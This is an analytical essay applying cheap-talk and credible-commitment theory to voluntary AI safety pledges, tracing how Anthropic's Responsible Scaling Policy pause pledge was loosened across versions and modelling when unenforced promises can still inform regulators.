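# Cheap Talk and Credible Commitment in Unenforced AI Safety Promises

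## What the cheap-talk critique says and which promises it targets

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse and, in some cases, to hold back a model they cannot make safe. Most come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models. Since 2023 these companies have made such promises to governments, at international summits and in their own policies. For the most part, outsiders cannot force the companies to keep them.

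The cheap-talk critique is the argument that such promises carry little or no information. It takes its name from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Making the promise costs the developer nothing.
2. Nobody outside the company can enforce it.
3. Breaking it can pay, for instance when a rival is about to release a stronger model.
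4. So a developer that would accept a real loss for safety and a developer that would not will both make the promise.
5. So hearing the promise should not change a listener's mind about the developer.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims that may hold for some promises but not others. Step 5 follows from step 4 by arithmetic. If three developers in ten are careful and all ten make the promise, then three in ten of those that promised are careful, which is what the listener believed beforehand.

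Someone judging a particular promise can check each step. Premise 1 fails if keeping part of the commitment requires the developer to give something up, such as staff, computing time or an earlier release. Checking premise 2 means reading the text closely to see what it binds the developer to and who can rewrite it, and looking at the law, since a developer may be liable for breaking a promise. Premise 3 depends on what a company loses by going back on its word, such as its reputation, public goodwill and perhaps its own employees. It also depends on rivals, because a promise that would be ruinous for one company to keep alone may be worth keeping if everybody else keeps theirs. Step 4 is wrong if careless developers stay silent, which can be checked by seeing who has made the promise and who has not (when everyone has, game theorists call it pooling). Even where premises 1 to 3 all hold,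 step 4 does not follow automatically, because cheap talk can be honest when the speaker has no wish to mislead.

### The basic terms, with a job interview

In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. Their running example is a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco does not and considers the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job that suits a high-ability worker and an undemanding one that suits a low-ability worker. Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance.

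Game theorists call Sally's ability her type, the hidden trait that the audience wants to learn. In the AI case, a developer's type is "careful" if it would accept a real loss for safety and "careless" if it would not.

In Farrell and Rabin's numerical version of the interview, Rayco gets 1 if it places an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 if it places a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and 0 for either mismatch. Sally would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so after hearing her claim Rayco still considers the two cases equally likely. The demanding job is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to Rayco on average and the undemanding one 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so Rayco gives her the undemanding job whatever she says. An able Sally is worse off because she cannot make herself believed, and Rayco is worse off because it would average 2 instead of 1.5 if it knew her ability.

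This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. Sally gains nothing by saying something else, because Rayco is not listening, and Rayco gains nothing by listening, because Sally says the same thing regardless. The economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024) states the general result in his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, which is that if the sender always wants the same response from the receiver, every equilibrium is uninformative. If some sentence made Rayco more likely to offer the better job, every applicant would say it, and it would no longer tell Rayco anything.

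The critique compares the developer to Sally, and the public, customers and regulators to Rayco. The comparison is apt because a careless developer has a strong reason to convince a regulator that it is careful. But cheap talk is uninformative only if the speaker also has a motive to mislead. In another version of the example, a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, so she tells the truth about her ability and Rayco believes her without further proof.

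The interview leaves out a further difficulty. Sally reports a fact about herself today, whereas a developer promises what it will do later, with a model that does not exist yet and under commercial pressure that it may not foresee. Whether others have reason to believe such a promise is a question of credible commitment. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North takes two reasons for such belief from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. The maker may still want to keep the promise when the time comes, or may be unable to break it, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passed the Sirens.

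Critics of voluntary promises often make two complaints together. They say that a promise does not reveal which developers are careful, and that even a careful developer who makes it sincerely may not be able to keep it. Evidence for one complaint does not always support the other.

### The promises

The main promises since 2023, in order:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. More companies joined later.
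- September 2023: Anthropic published the first safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own before the next summit, in France. Four more joined afterwards.
- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 brought out frameworks around the time of the Paris summit.
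- December 2025: the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
- Autumn 2026: six companies signed a further White House accord, still voluntary in December according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms.

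In the White House's 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to "red-team" their models (to attack them in search of weaknesses, with outside experts taking part) for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the capacity to copy themselves. They also promised to share safety information with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. Other promises were to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on each significant new model, fund research on societal risks, and build systems for problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4. The companies meant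 the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House described them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. This gap matters for the critique because a company could find something alarming in testing, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its word.

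*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 signatories on 30 indicators. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. The spread fits the critique fairly well because the companies had all made the same promises, so knowing that a company had signed told an outsider little about how much it would do. The 17% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores were based on public disclosures and a company may guard its weights well while saying little about how. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done had they promised nothing.

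The Seoul commitments went further on the point that the White House text left open. Companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. The signatories included companies outside the United States, such as Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. They kept some freedom, since their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly. The promise to publish a framework was unusually easy to check. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty eventual signatories had no published framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

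### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rest on what their designers call if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In his example, a model reaches a capability threshold if it could coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such help, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot provide those safeguards should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

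Whether a company acts then depends on the tests. The ideal test would give capable novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so developers use substitutes, most often questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to manage the real task, although testers who prompt it poorly can miss an ability that it has. A high score may mean that the model is dangerous or only that it has memorized similar questions. Some companies therefore leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

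OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR reviewed, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a model with "High" biological capability, which could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. For a model at the "Critical" level, which could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place during development as well.

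METR looked for nine elements across the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
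| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The count records whether a framework includes an element, not how strict that element is. Still, all twelve companies included a way to change their policy, while four set no conditions for halting development. Halting would probably set a company in a race back more than anything else on the list, so the critique matters most for that part of a framework.

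These provisions are no longer hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that during 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Premise 2 is also no longer true everywhere, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

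### Who presses the critique and who disputes it

Much of the public criticism rests on premise 3, the claim that breaking a promise can benefit the company that made it. The best-known version appeared in The Economist, where Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (2024), two former members of OpenAI's board, argued from their own experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (*AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares AI governance arrangements, adds that when one company lowers its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. Other critics object to the texts of the promises. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an early attack on Anthropic's policy, objected to vague thresholds and to an escape clause that "kills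 commitments". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported a similar complaint from the French group CeSIA, which thinks the newest promise, the Paris Call, lacks teeth.

Defenders of voluntary commitments respond to the critique in different ways. Karnofsky's best argument is that these commitments let companies try out rules that regulators could later enforce, and plan safeguards before they need them. This is compatible with the critique, because a promise can be poor evidence about the company that makes it and still be a useful draft of a law. The law firm Kelley Drye disputes premise 2, arguing in *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies over the promises they make to consumers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation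 in AI development* (2021) also supports voluntary commitments, but in its game-theory model, those who commit and then act unsafely can face sanctions. It therefore defends a stronger kind of promise than most AI companies have made.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, offered a more qualified defense from the Paris summit in February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he wrote that voluntary commitments are a better place to start than critics tend to think. Good rules are hard to write before anyone has tried them, and airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before those practices became the basis of federal regulation. A public promise also puts a company's reputation at stake, though only if governments and the public pay attention. He also acknowledged that companies can withdraw whenever they like with few immediate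 consequences, that competition pushes them to cut corners, and that AI may not have the decades aviation had to work out its standards.

Later events have partly supported both halves. California made publishing frameworks a legal duty. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a Future of Life Institute panel concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to stop development near specified danger thresholds. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. The institute campaigns for tougher action on AI, and its choice of reviewers reflects that, so "weakened" is partly a judgment about how much the companies conceded by revising the wording.

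## Reading the promise: what it binds the developer to and who can change it

Whether a company has weakened a promise depends on what the promise bound it to. Finding out requires reading the text, with as much attention to the clause on amendments as to the clause on pausing.

The economist Thomas Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explains what makes a promise binding. In one example, a buyer wants to convince a seller that he will not pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. Saying so achieves nothing, since any buyer would say it. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller can believe him, because going higher would gain him less than $4,000 and lose him $5,000. The bet works because the buyer has given up an option, the seller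 can see that he has, and he cannot easily get it back. If he could cancel the bet whenever he liked, the seller would hold out until he did.

Schelling saw the same logic in company law. The right to be sued lets a company make promises that other people will rely on, even though it sounds like a burden.

### Why a sincere plan can fail later

A promise can also fail when its maker is sincere. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice, and people build because they foresee this. Economists call the government's plan time-inconsistent, because the best plan to announce today is not the best one to carry out later.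 The reversal is predictable from the start, since it doesn't depend on the government learning anything new.

A pledge to pause has the same structure. Suppose it brings a developer trust worth 4 now, in the form of recruits, customers and patient regulators. If a model later turns out to be dangerous, the developer will lose 10 by pausing, even after counting the safety it gains. It already has the 4 by then, so pausing would leave it with 4 − 10 = −6, while rewriting the pledge would leave it with 4. A developer that is free to rewrite the pledge will therefore do so. Listeners can work this out when the developer makes the pledge, so they give it no trust, and the developer gains nothing from pledging.

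Now suppose the developer can bind itself and has a one in five chance of having to pause. The binding pledge is then worth 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so keeping the freedom to revise it leaves the developer 2 worse off.

Most real promises fall in between, because revising them is awkward but possible. Suppose the effort and embarrassment of a rewrite amount to a loss of 3. The developer will pause if it would lose less than 3 by pausing, and rewrite the promise if it would lose more. A promise that can be amended can therefore be decent evidence that the developer will make small sacrifices, but poor evidence that it will make large ones.

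These arguments suggest four questions to ask of any text:

- Is the trigger definite enough for an outsider to tell when the developer has met it?
- Who decides that the developer has met it?
- What must the developer do then, and for how long?
- Who can amend the text, with whose consent and how much notice?

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) contained the industry's best-known pause pledge. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its own models were then at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures"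 for a model's level.

The details were unusually specific for a voluntary promise. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) and every three months. It designed the tests to give warning before a model reached the danger threshold. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the warning was false. If a model had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

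The policy was weaker on who decides and who can amend it. Anthropic ran and judged the tests itself. Its board could change the policy if it first consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust and published the change. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company, who select a share of the board that will eventually become a majority. The Trust can therefore influence who votes on an amendment, but the policy gives it only a right to be consulted on the amendment itself.

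Anthropic did give readers reason to think it would not use this power to drop the pledge. It expected most updates to be "incremental" and could imagine a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward an imminent catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat its own model as acceptable merely because other companies' models were also dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, it called the pledge perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It was more tentative in its launch announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it called the commitments its "current best guess".

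Two readers of the policy disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. When a critic complained that the policy left unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the pledge. After Anthropic dropped the pledge, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, brought up the exchange in the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, since they would change the policy if they didn't. Hubinger answered that he had said only that the lines were clear, not that they would stay the same. Both were right about the text, Hubinger on the trigger for a pause and Habryka on the amendment clause, but the amendment clause determined what happened.

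### How the pledge became version 3.0

In October 2024, version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but changed many of the related rules. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced preset tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from being dangerous. It also dropped the fixed safety buffer and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It tightened the policy in other ways, adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and starting to write formal reports on capabilities and safeguards. On its web page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged small lapses under the old rules, such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

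Version 2.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy broadened the emergency exception to the pledge, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. This change mattered most to the pledge, but the changelog does not list it. The wording was still in a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under it, if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

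Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and withdrew its promise to define each new level's tests by the time it had models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the weights. The company argued that the risks did not depend much on theft by a few insiders. That may be right, but Anthropic eased the standard in the same month that it first activated level 3 safeguards.

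On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic removed the language implying it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but kept its existing level 3 protections as a promise that holds whatever rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would follow only if others did or if it had a clear lead. In exchange, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models that only its staff use, and a public Roadmap of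 safety goals. Anthropic (2026) described the Roadmap's goals as public targets on which it would grade itself, not as "hard commitments".

The amendment clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to publish a revision before it took effect. Version 3.0 lets the company publish it as late as the day it takes effect.

Four more versions came out by July 2026:

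- Version 3.1 (April 2) made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause when nothing in the policy requires it. The company said that this had been true all along.
- Version 3.2 (April 29) let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May 26) revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.
- Version 3.4 (July 8) required Anthropic to disclose when it has cut material from a public Risk Report. It also reduced the guaranteed readership of the uncut reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

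None of them restored the pledge.

### What the current texts bind developers to

Here is how the 2023 pledge and the promises to delay that remain in Anthropic's version 3.4 answer the four questions:

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model sets off the tests for the next safety level | A model can replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress; in addition, Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
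| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What must follow | A pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or has lost its lead, or until it matches its rivals' safeguards |
| Who can amend | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Notice to the public | Before the change takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

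The new trigger is partly numerical, but an outsider could hardly tell when Anthropic had met the full condition. Anthropic counts models as able to replace its researchers only if they do so at no more than about five times the cost. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, the threshold is 81-fold. The company must also judge whether AI plausibly caused the acceleration and how close its rivals are, and it concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its "best judgment". Outside these cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, and it could do that without pausing.

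Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. This check is stronger than any the Trust has over amendments. An outside firm also reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed the policy's procedures.

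OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept similar discretion. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave the final decision on safeguards to its own leadership, advised by an internal safety group. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also left the decisions to internal bodies, and it noted that its measures might protect society only if other developers took similar ones. Neither company gave outsiders a vote on amendments. Even a firm-sounding "we will" in any of these three frameworks therefore applies only until the company changes the document.

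### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic said that the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic said the danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high, though, and even a large laboratory trial was inconclusive. US policy had also shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

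The fullest defense came from Karnofsky, the early proponent of if-then commitments, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the old policy would probably have forced Anthropic to pause, potentially for years, once its models reached capabilities that its leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. He did not think a pause by Anthropic alone would be good for safety. Rivals would carry on, and the public would see the pause as a false alarm because the evidence was still ambiguous. He had always regarded the first policy as a draft, and he took responsibility for the change.

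Karnofsky's best argument is that a strict consequence puts pressure on the tests. Everyone at Anthropic knew that declaring a model over the line could be extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it was not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. The worked example supports his argument, since a developer that cannot rewrite its pledge but grades its own tests can save the same 10 by failing to find the danger. A strict consequence is of limited use while the company decides whether the trigger has been met. Giving that decision to somebody else could also fix the problem, but Anthropic kept it and instead dropped most of the consequence.

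Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favor it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the exception for rivals, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option, and had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that it would be evaluating its own performance. They also worried that other developers would loosen their promises without offering more transparency. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

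The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic had benefited from their reliance. He said he would now read its policies as containing "no commitments, only statements of intent". He did credit the company with announcing the change before it had to break the pledge, and agreed that keeping a bad promise purely for its own sake would make little sense. He quoted Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that much of the original text and many of his colleagues' statements had made the commitments look more binding than they were, and called this poor judgment.

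### Learning or retreat?

Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about learning from design flaws. A company that had merely found its promise too burdensome would say the same, so testing the claim requires evidence that would differ between the two cases.

A company that is learning can warn people early. Anthropic did act before any model had forced a pause, which counts in its favor, but the public got the news on the day the new policy took effect. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and according to Thomas, staff could follow early discussion of it from January of that year. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2, which still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who joined the company or praised it because of that sentence could reasonably feel misled. Karnofsky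 mentions the long effort in answering what a commitment is worth if its maker can revise it at any time. A year of work does show that revising the policy took considerable effort, though most of that year passed out of public view.

A developer that changes a promise because it has learned something should also be able to persuade someone who does not profit from the change. Anthropic did not need any outsider's consent to make its change. It consulted the Trust, whose members have no financial stake, but neither the policy nor the announcement says what the Trust advised.

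A developer that revises its rules as it learns should sometimes make them stricter. Several of Anthropic's revisions did this for reporting: Risk Reports cover some internal models, the Trust has gained powers over outside review, and the company must now disclose its redactions. The major changes on pausing all loosened the rules. Version 2.0 widened the exception, and version 3.0 removed the general pledge. A simple count of revisions would miss this difference, so it is better to look only at the provisions that would constrain the company most.

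The most telling check, which comes from Kydland and Prescott, is whether the company could have foreseen its reason for changing the promise when it made it. Anthropic seems to have discovered only later how ambiguous the tests would be. But version 2.2 already had a rule for ambiguity, which was to treat a model as over the line if Anthropic could not show that it was under. The company followed that rule when it activated level 3 safeguards in May 2025, so ambiguity alone did not require dropping the pledge. The main reason was that pausing while rivals raced ahead would hurt the company and, in Anthropic's view, make the world less safe. Anthropic had anticipated that situation in 2023, in the footnote about a race to the bottom. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news.

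Karnofsky told critics on LessWrong that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. But he was not at Anthropic in 2023, and the people who wrote the first version said they expected mostly incremental updates. The record on the pause looks more like time inconsistency than learning. It also matches the case in which revising is awkward but possible. Anthropic built the level 3 safeguards, which it could do at what it called reasonable cost, and withdrew the promise that might have stopped its work for years.

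In July 2026, a Future of Life Institute panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges. One would expect this if the four were responding to competition with each other. They could also have all learned that their thresholds were badly drawn, but the natural response would then be to redraw them. Anthropic, whose reasons are the best documented, did redraw some of its thresholds, but it also removed most of what was supposed to happen when a model crossed them.

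## When talk without penalties can still inform

A promise that its maker can rewrite at will is close to cheap talk, but it can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin call it a verbal confusion to conclude that a speaker who faces no penalty for lying has no reason to tell the truth. Although talk carries no penalty in itself, listeners act on it, and their actions affect the speaker. If a misled listener would make a decision that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest.

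A disaster would hurt a developer too, so it probably wants some restrictions on a very dangerous model, though fewer than a regulator would choose. If it wanted lax rules no matter how dangerous the model was, it would be in Sally's position in the job interview, and its reassurances would be worthless.

### How much a developer with mixed motives can say

The standard analysis of such partly shared interests is *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The actions the two would prefer differ by an amount b.

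Suppose the danger of a new AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the value, so the regulator sets the strictness of its rules equal to the danger it expects. The developer wants strictness to be lower than the true danger by b = 0.1. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wanted.

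Exact reports cannot work here. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.8 wants strictness of 0.7, so it would report 0.7 if the regulator took reports at face value. A regulator that expected this would add 0.1 to every report. The developer would then report 0.6, and so on without end.

Vague reports can work, because the only available lie may be too big to be worth telling. Let the developer say either "low" or "high", with the boundary at some danger level c. After "low", the regulator expects a danger halfway between 0 and c and sets strictness at c/2. After "high", it sets (1 + c)/2. Honesty is stable only if a developer exactly at the boundary doesn't care which word it uses, which means that its preferred strictness, c − b, lies midway between the two:

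c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2, so c = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.7. The message "below 0.7" leads to strictness of 0.35, and "above 0.7" leads to 0.85. The developer at the boundary wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. A developer at 0.8 wants 0.7, which is much closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits the danger. It would prefer to understate the danger slightly, but it can't do that with only two messages.

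A third message would not be credible. The equation in Wolitzky's lecture notes, adapted to a sender who wants less of the action rather than more, implies that each range must be narrower than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Two ranges, of 0.7 and 0.3, fit between 0 and 1. With three, even if the top range had almost no width, the other two would need widths of at least 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. At b = 0.01, seven ranges fit. At b = 0.25, the boundary between the two ranges reaches 1, so no developer would admit that its model is dangerous, however dangerous it is, and the regulator learns nothing.

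Two messages cut the regulator's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, and the developer gains by the same amount on average. Before hearing anything, the regulator expects a danger of 0.5. Reassurance lowers that to 0.35, while an admission raises it to 0.85. Because the regulator knows which way the developer is biased, it should react more than twice as strongly to bad news as to good.

Nobody can measure b, the gap between the developer's interests and its audience's, for a real company. It is larger when strict rules would cost the developer a lot and when other people would bear most of the harm. For a release that decides whether a company keeps up with its rivals, b could easily be too large for the company's safety statements to convey any information.

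The model also shows only that talk can inform, not that it will. Even where interests overlap, a regulator could ignore developers as Rayco ignores Sally, and they would then have no reason to choose their words carefully. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible among people who share a language and have no reason to lie, and most of the evidence supports them. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, messages carried less information as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but more than the theory allowed. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A round price costs nothing to post, yet buyers seem to read it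 as a sign that the seller is in a hurry, and patient sellers avoid it because they don't want the low offers. Neither setting is much like a company with billions of dollars at stake, so I would not count on AI developers to be more honest than the theory predicts.

### Promises about what a developer will do

For statements about plans rather than facts, Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together and have several equally good restaurants to choose from. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. Her message is self-signaling, because she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. It is also self-committing, because once she thinks he believes it, she wants to go there. Roberto can safely believe her, although she would face no penalty for going elsewhere.

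A pledge to pause fails both tests. It is not self-committing, because being believed does not reduce what the developer would lose by pausing. It is also not self-signaling, because a developer that intends to continue would still want recruits and regulators to think it will stop.

Some promises can inform listeners even without penalties. Suppose labels on AI-generated images are useful only if the big companies all use the same technical format, and a developer announces which format it will use. If the others believe the announcement and adopt that format, the developer will want to use it too, which makes the promise self-committing. The promise is also self-signaling, because the developer would gain nothing by steering the others toward a format it planned to avoid. However, promises like this are the ones that least need enforcing. Other promises, such as an offer to hold back if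 rivals do, pass only the self-committing test, and the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that listeners should not believe them.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, goes further, arguing that explicit ethical commitments signal a developer's intentions only if the developers that make them reliably act on them. This claim is too strong for the labeling format, but it is right about the pause pledge, and most of the promises people worry about resemble the pledge.

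Anthropic's withdrawal of its general pledge in February 2026 is better evidence of what it would do than the 2023 pledge was. Careful and careless developers would both rather have the public think that they would pause, so a developer still planning to pause on its own would have had little reason to give up the pledge and take the criticism that followed.

### When listeners can check the evidence

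Some of what developers publish, such as a test result that an outsider can reproduce, is not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of cheap talk, in which a speaker can say anything, from models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if people cannot lie, their silence counts against them. In the Stanford course lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Kevin Smith gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades too. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, so those above 2.45 also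 reveal theirs, and so on until only the very worst have nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for AI, regulators would not need to require safety reports, because every developer except the worst would publish its results to avoid being taken for the worst.

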